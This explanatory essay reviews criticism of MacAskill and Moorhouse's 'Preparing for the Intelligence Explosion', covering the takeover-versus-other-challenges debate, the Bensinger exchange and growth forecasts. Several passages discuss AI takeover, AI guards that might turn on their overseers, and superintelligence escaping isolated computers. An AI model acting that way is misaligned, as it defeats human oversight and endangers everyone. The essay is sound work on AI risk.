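# Criticism and debate over Forethought's "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion"

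## What Forethought argued

An intelligence explosion is a very rapid and sustained rise in the collective capabilities of AI systems. People who think one may come soon have mostly worried about losing control of AI. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse accepted that worry but argued that it covers only part of the problem. They wrote that AI able to do the work of scientific researchers could produce a century of technological progress in a decade, which would bring new weapons, new routes to dictatorship, and many problems that still sound like science fiction. They argued that society should start preparing for the whole range of problems now.

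The paper appeared on 11 March 2025. Its publisher, Forethought, is a research nonprofit in Oxford funded by private donations. According to its *About us* page, Forethought studies how to navigate the transition to a world with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans in essentially every cognitive domain. MacAskill is a moral philosopher who helped found effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Moorhouse previously worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and Longview Philanthropy, according to his Forethought profile.

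Rob Wiblin, interviewing MacAskill for the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, introduced the paper as the statement of Forethought's priorities and vision. In August 2026, Forethought still described its mission on its *Careers* page as helping to "prepare for the intelligence explosion".

MacAskill came round to the subject after initial doubts. Some years earlier, he had written an article doubting that people alive today occupy an unusually important moment in history. In 2012 and 2013 he took part in seminars for *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of advanced AI, and found them frustrating because he thought such speculation would have little effect. He told 80,000 Hours that he had been wrong, because the early work on misaligned AI turned out to be enormously influential. He pursued the new research partly because he hoped that early thinking about AI's other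 consequences might also be influential.

### The all-or-nothing view

MacAskill and Moorhouse oppose a view common among people who expect superintelligence, which is that the outcome depends entirely on alignment. Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers or users intend. On this view, if alignment fails, misaligned AI systems will permanently disempower humanity (an "AI takeover"), and earlier work on other problems, such as the law of asteroid mining, will no longer matter. If alignment succeeds, a superintelligent adviser will be able to do that work better and faster than people can. Its proponents conclude that people working on such problems should work on alignment instead.

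As examples of the view, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites in a footnote a 2011 paper by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI alignment, and a 2021 post by the researcher Beth Barnes. It notes in another footnote that the field of AI governance has not been exclusively concerned with misalignment, so its criticism applies to a way of thinking among some people who expect superintelligence, not to everyone who works on AI policy.

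MacAskill and Moorhouse dispute the claim that aligned superintelligence will solve every other problem, though not the claim that a takeover would make those problems moot. The first claim assumes that the other problems can be left until superintelligence arrives, and that the people who control it by then will want to use it to solve them. They think both assumptions often fail. They call the wider work "AGI preparedness". AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that performs at least as well as the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks.

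### From faster research to harder decisions

The first of the argument's four steps concerns research. MacAskill and Moorhouse measure "AI research effort" by the number of human researchers, working remotely, who would be needed to match the contribution of all the AI systems now running. When that number equals the human research workforce, AI has reached what they call human parity. From then on, the supply of researchers no longer depends on how many people there are to train. Because AI research effort is growing hundreds of times faster than human research effort, they think it more likely than not that a century's worth of progress would follow within ten years. They think so even without a software feedback loop, in which automated AI research keeps accelerating because each doubling of research effort more than doubles software performance.

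"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" uses "technological progress" broadly, to include scientific discoveries and other intellectual advances as well as machines. Forethought expects this progress to speed up unevenly. Mathematics and computer science, where researchers can get far by reasoning and simulation, would advance quickly, while drug development would still have to wait for human trials. Forethought also expects a later "industrial explosion", as robots learn to build factories and more robots without being limited by human labour. Most of the challenges in the paper do not depend on this second explosion, though it would make several of them worse.

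The second step of the argument is that faster technology brings consequential decisions closer together, many of them hard to reverse. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* defines a "grand challenge" as a development whose handling significantly affects the value of present and future life. A footnote sets the threshold for "significantly" at one thousandth of the difference in value between immediate, painless human extinction and a civilisation in which everyone is perfectly moral and works together for the best outcome. Decisions about the development must change the expected value of Earth-originating life by at least that much.

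Nobody could calculate this for a real policy, and the paper does not try to. The definition covers more than the older idea of existential risk, which the philosopher Toby Ord defines as a risk to humanity's long-term potential. A technology that might let a totalitarian regime permanently seize one per cent of all resources would be a grand challenge, though most of humanity's potential would survive it. The definition also covers a stable world dictatorship that a revolution could overthrow in principle but almost certainly never would. It does not require anyone to care about the distant future, since someone who values only the next few decades can apply the same test to those decades.

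MacAskill and Moorhouse sort the challenges into ten families. The first four are AI takeover; highly destructive technologies, such as engineered pathogens and swarms of insect-sized drones; mechanisms that concentrate power, such as a robot army loyal to one ruler; and mechanisms that lock in values, such as AI officials whose loyalty never wavers. The next two are digital minds, which covers what people owe to AI systems that may be conscious, and space, which covers who owns what lies beyond the Earth. New competitive pressures may reward whichever country or company takes the fewest safety precautions, and AI persuasion may damage public reasoning, although MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI's overall effect on reasoning to be good. Abundance is also a challenge, because a society can fail to share great wealth or use it well. The last family is unknown unknowns, which they suspect may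 include most of the technology to come.

Space best illustrates what MacAskill and Moorhouse have in mind, partly because nobody in the example need get hurt. Countries with a temporary lead in technology have often made it lasting by taking land. Russia grew about fiftyfold between the mid-1500s and 1900, in part because it had better weapons than its neighbours, and the modern state is still powerful largely because of that territory. Far more resources are available in space. Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, and materials that are scarce here are much more plentiful in asteroids and on other planets. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a country or company that reached these resources first could come to dominate all the others without using force or making anyone poorer in absolute terms.

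The same could happen with other stars. Forethought estimates that accelerating ten billion one-kilogram probes to 99 per cent of the speed of light would take less than a minute's worth of the Sun's output. It also thinks a settled star system may be easier to defend than to attack, in which case the first division of the stars would last indefinitely. In the nearer case, Forethought argues, clear international law would help because other countries would be more likely to step in against an illegal grab while they were still strong enough. Diplomats would need to take this up in the coming years only if the intelligence explosion is near.

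### The missile crisis in 31 hours

MacAskill and Moorhouse use a thought experiment to explain why the pace of the changes on that list matters, even though societies have dealt with new technologies before. They imagine everything that people discovered, built and fought over between 1925 and 2025 happening in the ten years after 1925. The Manhattan Project starts three months before the bomb falls on Hiroshima. The Second World War lasts about seven months. The Cuban missile crisis begins in late 1928 and lasts 31 hours. President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Vasily Arkhipov, the Soviet naval officer who talked his captain out of launching a nuclear torpedo, has less than an hour to do it.

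The real crisis lasted thirteen days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if the Americans had had to decide within twenty-four hours, they would have taken a different course, "filled with far more risks".

The comparison depends on people not speeding up along with their inventions. If everything ran ten times faster, including thought, the same history would happen on earlier dates. MacAskill and Moorhouse offer a second version, in which the century takes its full hundred years but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Institutions also have procedures that take a fixed amount of time. The US Food and Drug Administration held its key meeting on the Pfizer COVID vaccine almost a month after the final trial results came out. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests in a footnote that this may be because the agency must announce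 such meetings at least fifteen days ahead.

Robert Kennedy's remark is fairly thin evidence, since it is one participant's judgement about something that did not happen, and his brother had no superintelligent advisers. MacAskill and Moorhouse grant that such advisers might help significantly, but argue that human brains and official calendars would still determine how fast anyone acts on the advice. When Wiblin asked whether Congress might sit around the clock, MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he doubted this would be anywhere near enough. He expected private companies to hand work over to AI quickly and governments to lag because of procurement rules and worries about data privacy. That seems to me the stronger form of the argument, since it does not depend on a single Cold War episode.

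"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" argues that fast progress brings its own difficulties, but not that it is worse overall than slow progress. MacAskill went further in the interview, saying that he personally expects the change to come too fast and would like to slow it down. He said that economic growth of around 10 per cent a year, roughly China's pace at its peak, sounds about right to him.

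MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that people should leave many problems to later, better AI, which they call "punting". But they argue that some problems will arrive before AI can help with them, and that some solutions are available only before then. They conclude that preparation should begin now, with measures ranging from AI tools for civil servants to treaties on outer space, many of them cheap enough to be worth having even if an intelligence explosion never happens.

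### What has to be true

All of this depends on an intelligence explosion happening. MacAskill and Moorhouse think one is more likely than not this century and may well begin within a decade, but they allow that progress could stall and that deep learning could matter only about as much as the personal computer did. Their forecast also describes what happens by default, if nobody agrees to slow AI down. MacAskill volunteered to 80,000 Hours that superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting world events, do not share many of his views on this subject.

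Most of the list, including digital rights and space law, also assumes that humans keep control. A treaty dividing up the asteroids is useful only if the governments that signed it still decide what happens to the asteroids. MacAskill and Moorhouse give no argument that alignment will succeed, but they do not need one for every item, because some of the dangers could arise before AI systems are able to take over. They expect that a group of people could seize a country with AI's help before AI systems could do so alone, because the group would start out with money, offices and allies.

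*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calls the risk of AI takeover substantial and more neglected than it should be, and accepts that there are reasonable arguments for expecting takeover by default without a concerted effort to prevent it. It explicitly declines to discuss the risk in depth because others have already done so, and refers readers to work by Richard Ngo and colleagues and by Joe Carlsmith. This is a sensible division of labour for a paper about neglected problems, but it left the paper open to criticism. Readers who thought takeover the most likely outcome found their main question deferred to other people's papers, and then read in the conclusion that "a single-issue voter on AI" is probably making a mistake.

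### Where the argument went next

Some critics hold that preventing AI takeover matters so much more than the other challenges that preparing for those is almost irrelevant. Others dispute the forecast of a century of technological progress in a decade, with some finding it too fast and others too slow. People also disagree about whether anyone can do much useful work in advance, even if the forecast is right and humans stay in charge.

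These arguments started in the comments on the paper's announcement on LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place, and the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site. They resumed in August 2025 with "Better Futures", a series of Forethought essays that MacAskill introduced in *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (2025). He treated the value of the future as the product of Surviving, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe that leaves the future worth almost nothing, and Flourishing, how good the future is if we avoid one. He argued that Flourishing has more room for improvement, and commenters replied that he was too hopeful about Surviving. Moorhouse, who co-wrote two of the essays, took readers' questions in a *Better Futures Discussion Thread*.

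A sharper exchange began after Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They argue that building superintelligence with anything like current methods would kill everyone, and they call for a worldwide halt. MacAskill reviewed the book critically. Rob Bensinger, their colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, responded in *A reply to MacAskill on "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), taking MacAskill to be broadly content with how AI development was going. MacAskill replied that Bensinger had misread him. He said that he expected massive acceleration and considered it the key challenge, and that he had said so in the March paper.

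## Should preventing AI takeover come before everything else?

Greg Colbourn, who works on promoting a pause in AI development, argued that preventing takeover should come first. Commenting on the EA Forum announcement of the March paper, he called the paper interesting but of little practical value, because it assumes that someone can align or control a superintelligence. He wrote that nobody has shown this to be possible even in theory, let alone likely in the time left before an intelligence explosion, and he thinks there are good arguments that it is impossible.

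*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* says to expect AI systems that can outsmart humans, and acknowledges that no widely accepted method exists for aligning or controlling them. Colbourn concluded from this that takeover is the default outcome and "trumps all the others" on the paper's list of challenges. In his view, robot armies loyal to a dictator and races for the asteroids become problems only if humans stay in control of superintelligence. He puts the chance of takeover at about 90 per cent, and thinks the other 10 per cent depends mostly on exotic factors that nobody can influence.

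He also asked where the lower estimates come from. The paper cites a survey of AI researchers in which just over half gave at least a 10 per cent chance that human failure to control AI would cause extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. Colbourn asked what happens in the other 90 per cent of cases if the chance of takeover is only 10 per cent. He had asked this on the forum before and had not received an answer that satisfied him.

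He proposes an enforced global moratorium on superintelligence, lasting until someone can build it safely or the world collectively decides to accept the remaining risk. A moratorium would also remove most of the other challenges, so he thinks they can wait until it ends.

In reply to the all-or-nothing view, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that some work cannot wait for superintelligence, even if alignment succeeds. They agree that other work can, such as searching by hand for new drugs that AI will soon find much faster. But the United States and China would have to agree to share the benefits of superintelligence before either wins the race to it, because the winner would have no reason to sign. They could agree now, since each may prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of future power to a 20 per cent chance of all of it.

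That is a good answer to someone who expects alignment to succeed, but Colbourn expects neither country to win. The paper's argument that measures against takeover can make other dangers worse bears more directly on his position. Merging all advanced AI development into one project would ease the pressure to cut corners on safety, but would also give enormous power to whoever ran it. People who work only on takeover therefore have a reason to understand the other challenges, though not necessarily to work on them.

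### Moorhouse's replies

Moorhouse agreed that anyone who thinks takeover is overwhelmingly likely should focus on preventing it, if necessary by preventing superintelligence. He called the current effort "embarrassingly inadequate". But he denied that a risk should receive all available resources just because it would ruin everything else. A car crash on the way to a wedding would undo all the preparations, but couples do not spend nearly all their money on car safety.

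Colbourn replied that car crashes are unlikely, and proposed a different analogy in which one of the couple is about to leave for Mars and half the engineers and scientists on the guest list are convinced that the mission is a death trap. In that case, Colbourn argued, it makes sense to spend the whole wedding budget on stopping the launch. Moorhouse said he had meant only the abstract point. Colbourn accepted that point but said it did not affect this case, because the risk is so large.

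Moorhouse and Colbourn also read the word "default" differently. Moorhouse takes it to mean what happens if nobody makes a specific effort to prevent it. A car whose driver never steers out of oncoming traffic will crash, but it would be misleading to call a fatal crash the default outcome of a road trip. The sentence Colbourn quoted from the paper includes the words "without concerted efforts to prevent it". To get from there to 90 per cent, he also needs to show that those efforts will fail, and for that he relies on his claim that alignment may be impossible.

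On the other 90 per cent of cases, Moorhouse argued that people can reasonably reject a prediction without describing the alternative. In the 1970s some writers predicted that population growth would exhaust basic materials and bring a kind of collapse by 2000. Their opponents could not have named the advances in farming that would prevent it. Colbourn answered that those opponents at least had sound theoretical arguments, and that nobody has any for surviving superintelligence. Moorhouse thinks the arguments on both sides are messier than that, and that humanity will more likely than not avoid a full takeover.

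Their most concrete disagreement was about reliability. Colbourn said that superintelligence would need at least "13 9s" of safety, meaning a failure rate below one in ten trillion, while the best current techniques do not reach three 9s. He was referring to published results such as a 99 per cent reduction in jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Moorhouse replied that engineers build safe aircraft out of parts that sometimes fail, because they know the failure rates and can add backups. He had no informed view on whether anyone will come to understand AI systems that well, and said this was a reason to be "pretty freaked out". Backups help only if they fail independently, and copies of one AI model may share the same flaw.

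### From 1 per cent to 90 per cent

Moorhouse suggested that the disagreement might be less sharp than it seems, using the example of an optimist who puts the chance of takeover at 1 per cent and a pessimist who puts it at 60 per cent. Work on preventing takeover is 60 times as important to the pessimist as to the optimist. Work on the other challenges matters only if there is no takeover, which the optimist considers 99 per cent likely and the pessimist 40 per cent. That work is therefore still 40/99, or about 0.4, times as important to the pessimist as to the optimist.

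However, the choice between the two kinds of work depends on their relative value, which changes much more. Dividing 60 by 40/99 gives about 150, so the pessimist should value work on preventing takeover, relative to other work, about 150 times as highly as the optimist does. At Colbourn's 90 per cent, the figure is 90 divided by 10/99, or about 890. If the optimist valued an hour of either kind of work equally, Colbourn should value an hour spent preventing takeover about 890 times as much as an hour of other work, so the example supports Colbourn more than Moorhouse intended.

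Moorhouse assumed that the two problems are equally tractable, meaning that an extra hour of work removes the same fraction of either, and equally neglected, meaning that neither field is so crowded that others have already done the most useful work. The optimist and the pessimist must also agree on both assumptions, and they probably would not. People who put the chance of takeover at 90 per cent usually think alignment is extremely hard. If it is, an hour of alignment research removes less of the risk, and the figure of 890 is too high.

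Colbourn avoids this problem because he relies on a moratorium rather than alignment research. He thinks the calculation understates his case, since other work would be redundant if the moratorium succeeded and almost certainly wasted if it failed. His ranking therefore depends less on the 90 per cent figure than on whether campaigners can bring about a moratorium.

### Bensinger and MacAskill

Bensinger and MacAskill argued over much the same question after MacAskill reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MacAskill had objected that the book skips the period between roughly human-level AI and strong superintelligence. He wrote that people would first align systems slightly weaker than AGI, then use those systems to help align AGI, and continue in this way with more capable systems, so they would not have to align a superintelligence unaided.

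Bensinger thought that a great deal had to go right for this to work. Alignment must be easy enough to solve with AI help, and progress must stay gradual even once AI does AI research. The less careful companies must turn out to be careful, or someone must stop them. Whoever ends up with superintelligence must then use it well. He doubted that anyone could be more than 90 per cent confident that all of this would happen, which leaves at least a one in ten chance of ruin. He said people would not let their families board a plane with those odds, and he could not understand why MacAskill sounded so calm.

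He also denied that gradual progress helps much. He argued that a general who receives one new soldier a day will eventually have enough for a coup, and that testing him while he is weak reveals little about what he will do when he is strong. The analogy shows that small steps are not safe merely because they are small, but it leaves out the guards in MacAskill's scheme, which are AI systems that grow more capable along with the ones they guard against. Bensinger replied that these guards would not help, because AI systems weak enough to trust would probably be stumped by alignment or confidently wrong about it, while more capable ones might work against the people they were supposed to help.

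Several people who know MacAskill's views told Bensinger he had misread them in his summary, including Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt, who work on AI safety at Redwood Research. Shlegeris guessed that MacAskill put the chance of takeover at around 5 per cent and considered that risk far too high. Shlegeris also said people at Bensinger's institute often hear "this will probably be fine" as a guarantee. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, took a middle position. He thought one sentence of the review, read literally, rejected nearly any restriction on AI companies, but that MacAskill must have meant to reject only a crude and immediate global ban.

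wdmacaskill, as MacAskill signs himself on LessWrong, accepted that he had worded that sentence poorly. He was also "somewhat sympathetic" to the complaint of a "missing mood", meaning that the review did not sound as alarmed as its author's beliefs warranted. He was happy to say that the option of slowing AI down would be extremely valuable, and that "the current situation is f-ing crazy".

MacAskill then listed the views that Bensinger had wrongly attributed to him. He does not want governments to be passive, does not oppose government monitoring of computing power, and does not trust whoever builds superintelligence to use it wisely. In fact, he expects humanity to mishandle the future even if alignment goes well.

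MacAskill calls his strategy "everything and the kitchen sink". He thinks the risk of takeover is high but not extremely high, for example 1 to 40 per cent. His own estimate is 1 to 10 per cent, depending on the exact definition. At that level, he argues, many technical and political measures would each help a little, several are easy, and people should pursue most of them at once. He worries that calls for a total halt drive people away from this work. He once tried to persuade a potential donor who took takeover seriously and could have doubled philanthropic spending on AI safety. The conversation failed because the donor thought "AI safety" meant stopping AI and considered that a dumb idea.

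Bensinger conceded that he had been overconfident, though he still thought the review would mislead most readers. He also told Shlegeris that he cared much more about agreement on slowing down and monitoring AI than about whether the risk was 20 to 50 per cent or higher. That narrows the dispute considerably, because even a 10 per cent risk, the top of MacAskill's own range, would justify a halt if nothing else could reduce it. MacAskill rejects the claim that nothing else makes a meaningful difference. One commenter asked him how his many small measures would add up to a delay of several decades or to a superintelligence that does not kill everyone. MacAskill had said he was unlikely to respond further. The question is fair, but both sides have a case to prove, since nobody has shown that the small measures would fail either.

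Bensinger's pessimism came partly from how AI companies behave. In a passage that mixes his own views with a colleague's, he recalled that people had spent years debating whether a superintelligence could escape from a computer cut off from every network, and that companies then rushed to connect their strongest AI systems to the internet. He wrote that they also make promises and "then roll them back at the earliest inconvenience". This behaviour is a good reason to doubt that companies would follow MacAskill's step-by-step scheme carefully. It is weaker evidence of how likely takeover is, since companies could be just as careless whether the chance were 5 per cent or 90 per cent.

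### Surviving and flourishing

MacAskill (2025) argued in *Better Futures* that even if humanity avoids takeover, most of the value at stake would still be undecided. He used two factors, Surviving and Flourishing, where Surviving means avoiding both extinction this century and permanent disempowerment by AI systems that create nothing of value. He measured Flourishing as a share of the best future humanity could feasibly achieve.

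For illustration, he set Surviving at 80 per cent and Flourishing at 10 per cent, which are close to his own views. Multiplying them gives a value of 0.08, where 1 is the best feasible future. Removing every risk to survival would raise this to 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 0.80, a gain of 0.72, or 36 times as much. Raising Flourishing from 10 to 12.5 per cent would do as much good as eliminating all risk to survival.

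The argument gets weaker as the risk rises. If S stands for Surviving and F for Flourishing, ending the risk adds (1 − S) × F, while perfecting the surviving futures adds S × (1 − F). The two gains are equal when S equals F, so if Flourishing is 10 per cent, the chance of survival would have to fall to 10 per cent for them to match.

| Risk of catastrophe | Flourishing | Gain from ending the risk | Gain from perfecting the future | Ratio |
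|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 0.001 | 0.891 | 891 |
| 20% | 10% | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 |
| 50% | 10% | 0.05 | 0.45 | 9 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.09 | 0.09 | 1 |

In a LessWrong comment, wdmacaskill said that the risk this century only has to be below 90 per cent for Flourishing to be the larger problem, though the argument gets "a lot weaker" as the risk rises towards that level. The fall from 891 to 1 in the table is the same 890-fold shift as in Moorhouse's example, because both calculations depend on the odds of survival.

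This implies that if Colbourn accepted that a surviving civilisation would achieve only a tenth of what it could, he should regard the two problems as equally large even at 90 per cent risk. *Focusing on flourishing even when survival is unlikely* argues that even if nearly all the expected value of the future depends on surviving, an intervention's value can't be judged only by how much it raises the chance of survival, because interventions also differ in how good they make the future afterwards. The post grants that people who ignored this would not make a serious mistake. Colbourn could reply that nobody can do anything today to improve the few futures in which humans survive.

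That reply concerns tractability, which the numbers leave out. They compare complete solutions, but nobody can completely solve either problem. On the illustrative figures, a project that removed a tenth of the risk to survival would gain 0.002. A project on Flourishing could match that by closing 1/360 of its gap, but it is not clear that any existing project can do even that. In *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival*, MacAskill wrote that "if the argument falls down, it falls down here". He concludes only that the two kinds of work are roughly comparable.

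MacAskill does think that Flourishing is more neglected, since almost everyone wants to avoid dying and few people worry about subtle moral mistakes thousands of years from now. He added that for the risk to be high, many people at AI companies and in government would have to fail badly at pursuing their own interests. Commenters replied that this would not be so strange, because one company that is too optimistic about safety may be enough, and a person who refuses to build something dangerous seldom prevents others from building it. MacAskill called his argument a side point and said that perhaps he should have left it out.

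### How firm are the numbers?

The estimate of survival drew the most criticism. The post cited a forecast of about 4 per cent for extinction this century from the prediction site Metaculus, 1 per cent from a survey of superforecasters, and Toby Ord's 16 per cent for existential risk of all kinds. A commenter who works on alignment replied that people grow more pessimistic the longer they study the problem, and that their views should count for more than those of forecasters who have spent little time on it. Others answered that the field attracts people who are already worried, and that those who find the arguments weak have less reason to stay or to write about them. Nobody in the thread had data to separate the effect of study from that of selection. MacAskill, in the LessWrong comments on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival*, put his own figure a little below 20 per cent.

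The 10 per cent estimate for Flourishing matters just as much. A civilisation that survived might instead correct most of its mistakes and reach 90 per cent of the best feasible future. With an 80 per cent chance of survival, eliminating the remaining risk would then add 0.18 in expected value, while perfecting the future would add 0.08. Survival would come first even if takeover were unlikely.

MacAskill gives another reason to expect Flourishing to be low in worlds where someone's work really does prevent a catastrophe: a world that needed saving is probably badly coordinated and vulnerable in other ways. A commenter objected that competition between companies and countries drives AI risk but has also produced much of human progress, so the worlds at greatest risk might turn out well if they survive. MacAskill shares some of this preference for decentralised societies, but thinks history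 is a poor guide here. Free societies did well partly because they were good at science and growth, and he does not expect that advantage to last after AGI.

The other main objection is that survival could be bad. Multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1 never gives a negative result, but a future full of suffering could be worse than no future. One commenter gave the examples of wild animals, most of which may have bad lives, and digital minds that people create for their own use. If futures in which humanity survives were on average worse than nothing, raising the chance of survival would do harm, and improving the future would have to come first. Takeover may not be worth exactly zero either, since misaligned AI systems could create suffering or destroy other civilisations.

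MacAskill agreed that this was an important point and said it was part of why he wrote the series. He expects wild animals to be a tiny part of the future, outnumbered by digital beings more than a billion to one in the solar system alone. That makes the treatment of digital minds much more important, and it is not obvious what would help them. Another commenter noted that giving digital beings rights might protect them but could also leave humans outnumbered and effectively disempowered. The same commenter said that preventing extinction looks like one of the more reliable ways to do good. In a footnote to the essays, MacAskill estimates that bad things such as suffering deserve perhaps four to ten times as much weight as good things such as happiness. But he expects bad things to be rarer than missed opportunities for good, and hard to prevent, so he suspects that pursuing the benefits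 should usually come first, though he is "far from certain".

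## Is a century of progress in a decade too fast a forecast, or too slow?

MacAskill, Bensinger and Colbourn all expect AI progress to become very fast. How fast depends on when AI research effort matches that of human researchers, and on how quickly technology advances after that. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast of a "century in a decade", the decade begins soon after this parity, not in 2025. They allow for a lag of a few years before the extra research turns into new technology.

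### How the forecast works

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that companies could run about 25 times as many AI researchers each year as the year before, even if none of them became any smarter. The human research workforce grows by about 4 per cent a year. The estimate comes from multiplying two trends: the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5-fold a year, and the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold. In late 2022, for example, OpenAI charged $20 for a million tokens (fragments of text) from GPT-3.5, and by early 2025 the same amount from a better model cost about four cents.

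MacAskill and Moorhouse do not assume that this pace lasts. In their conservative case, AI reaches human parity just as power shortages stop training runs from growing, and there is no software feedback loop. Efficiency then improves 2.5-fold a year and the computing power for running models doubles each year, so AI research effort grows fivefold a year, or about 10 million-fold in a decade.

To turn research effort into technology, they use an equation from growth economics:

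growth rate of A = α × E^λ ÷ A^β

Here A is the level of technology, E is total research effort and α is a constant. The exponent λ accounts for "stepping on toes", when people working at the same time duplicate one another's work. With λ at 0.75, a hundred times as many researchers make progress only about 30 times as fast. The exponent β accounts for "fishing out", when each further advance takes more effort because people find the easy ideas first. MacAskill and Moorhouse set β at 2.4, following estimates by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues.

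With these values, 4 per cent more researchers each year produce technological growth of 0.75 × 4 ÷ 2.4, or 1.25 per cent. A century at that rate raises the level of technology about 3.5-fold. Doing the same in ten years requires progress ten times as fast, which takes about 21.5 times the research effort at the start because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. Keeping up that rate as ideas get harder to find requires effort to grow by 40 per cent a year instead of 4, which multiplies it by another 29 over the decade, for a total increase of roughly 620-fold. If effort climbs steadily instead of jumping at the start, it has to double about once a year, or increase about 1,000-fold over the decade.

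Researchers also need laboratories, equipment and time for experiments, so MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the requirement by a further factor of ten. In a footnote that gives some support for this figure, they treat physical inputs as 30 per cent of research, based on American spending data, and assume that these inputs do not grow. Thinking then has to increase 3.7 times as much at the start and grow about 43 per cent faster afterwards, which together come to a factor of about 12 over ten years.

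| | Growth in research effort over ten years |
|---|---|
| Needed, counting only thinking | 600-fold to 1,000-fold |
| Needed, allowing for experiments and equipment | 10,000-fold |
| Forecast, conservative case | 10 million-fold |
| Forecast, aggressive case | 100 trillion-fold |

The paper's table gives 10 million-fold growth for the conservative case, but the text a few pages later gives 10 billion-fold. The table matches the stated assumptions, since fivefold growth each year for ten years comes to 9.8 million-fold, while 10 billion-fold would require tenfold growth each year. The conclusion still holds, because 10 million is a thousand times the 10,000 needed.

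### What more thinking cannot replace

That margin depends on how the footnote combines thinking with equipment. In its formula, enough thinking can always make up for a shortage of equipment. Economists also use a more general formula with a parameter called ρ (rho), which measures how well one input can replace another. The footnote's formula is the special case where ρ is zero. If ρ is negative, a fixed supply of equipment caps output, however much thinking increases.

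Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, used the general formula to argue against a software feedback loop. AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, so if the supply of chips is fixed, adding researchers eventually stops helping. Epoch cited a study of American manufacturing in which ρ was about −0.4. Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) calculates that if AI research resembled manufacturing, software progress could never go more than about six times as fast as today. That limit rises to about 32 times if ρ is −0.2 and about 1,000 times if it is −0.1.

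Davidson doubts that economists' estimates from factories apply to AI research. Those estimates come from settings where the ratio of workers to machines varied by a factor of about two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. AI researchers would also keep getting smarter and faster, which isn't true of a factory that just adds more workers. Better algorithms also reduce the computation each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments.

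A sceptic could answer that only experiments close in size to the largest models matter. Davidson replies that the world can run fewer of those experiments than it could ten years ago, because training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. He thinks ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0, which would make chips a serious constraint only late in the process. Even so, he gives only a 10 to 40 per cent chance that better software alone could have the effect of 100,000 times more training computation within a year.

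Evidence from AI companies is limited and mixed. A post on the EA Forum compared staffing, wages and chip prices at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Chips and staff seemed to replace each other easily when the post measured total computing power for research, but hardly did when it counted experiments near the size of the largest models. The post favoured the second measure, but many of its figures were guesses.

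Epoch's objection concerns how fast AI progresses after AI research is automated, not when AI reaches human parity. MacAskill and Moorhouse can accept much of it, because their conservative case doesn't rely on a software feedback loop. But they still assume that algorithms keep improving 2.5-fold a year after training runs stop growing. If algorithms stopped improving, the yearly doubling of computing power would increase research effort about 1,000-fold. That would be enough if progress depended only on thinking, but they require ten times as much once they account for equipment.

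The same problem could affect science as a whole, where the forecast is less secure than its thousandfold margin suggests. Suppose ρ is −0.4 in their model, physical inputs are 30 per cent of research, and equipment does not grow. Even unlimited thinking from the first day would produce only about 45 years of progress in the decade. If ρ were −0.2, the limit would be about 110 years. Equipment would surely grow, because it would become extremely valuable, but then the forecast depends on how fast people and robots can build laboratories.

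In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse concede a related point that they credit to the economist Phil Trammell. Some experiments cannot start until others finish, so extra researchers may have less and less to do. In a simple model, 10 million times the research effort makes progress only 13 times as fast, and they write that the case for a century in a decade "no longer seems clear". Progress reaches that speed only at the end of the decade. If effort climbs steadily, the average is about seven times today's pace, or 70 years of progress in ten. The model also leaves out the fishing-out effect.

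"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" mainly replies that overall progress does not have to wait for the slowest field. Mathematics, computer science and simulation could advance enough to make up for a standstill in medicine. The paper also predicts that AI will get far more out of each experiment, since the most useful experiments would justify the equivalent of millions of years of researchers' thinking about their design. These are good reasons to expect a large acceleration, but they do not settle whether it would be fivefold or tenfold. A field that becomes much more productive can also shrink as a share of the economy, as farming did, so great advances in a few fields may raise overall productivity less than expected.

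AI researchers are divided on a similar question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey in which researchers judged the argument that AI doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent thought the argument about as likely to be right as wrong, and results were similar in earlier surveys going back to 2016.

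### Would AI speed up its own development?

Other readers thought the forecast was too cautious. One LessWrong commenter questioned how AI could replace human researchers without a software feedback loop, and would have been surprised if AI became as smart as those researchers but did not go on to improve itself.

wdmacaskill replied that he was using the term only for AI research that keeps accelerating once AI has automated it. AI could improve itself without passing that test. Even if AI implausibly never got smarter than people, he added, the number of AI researchers would still grow much faster than the number of human ones. The conservative case is therefore better understood as a lower bound than as a prediction that AI will stop at human level.

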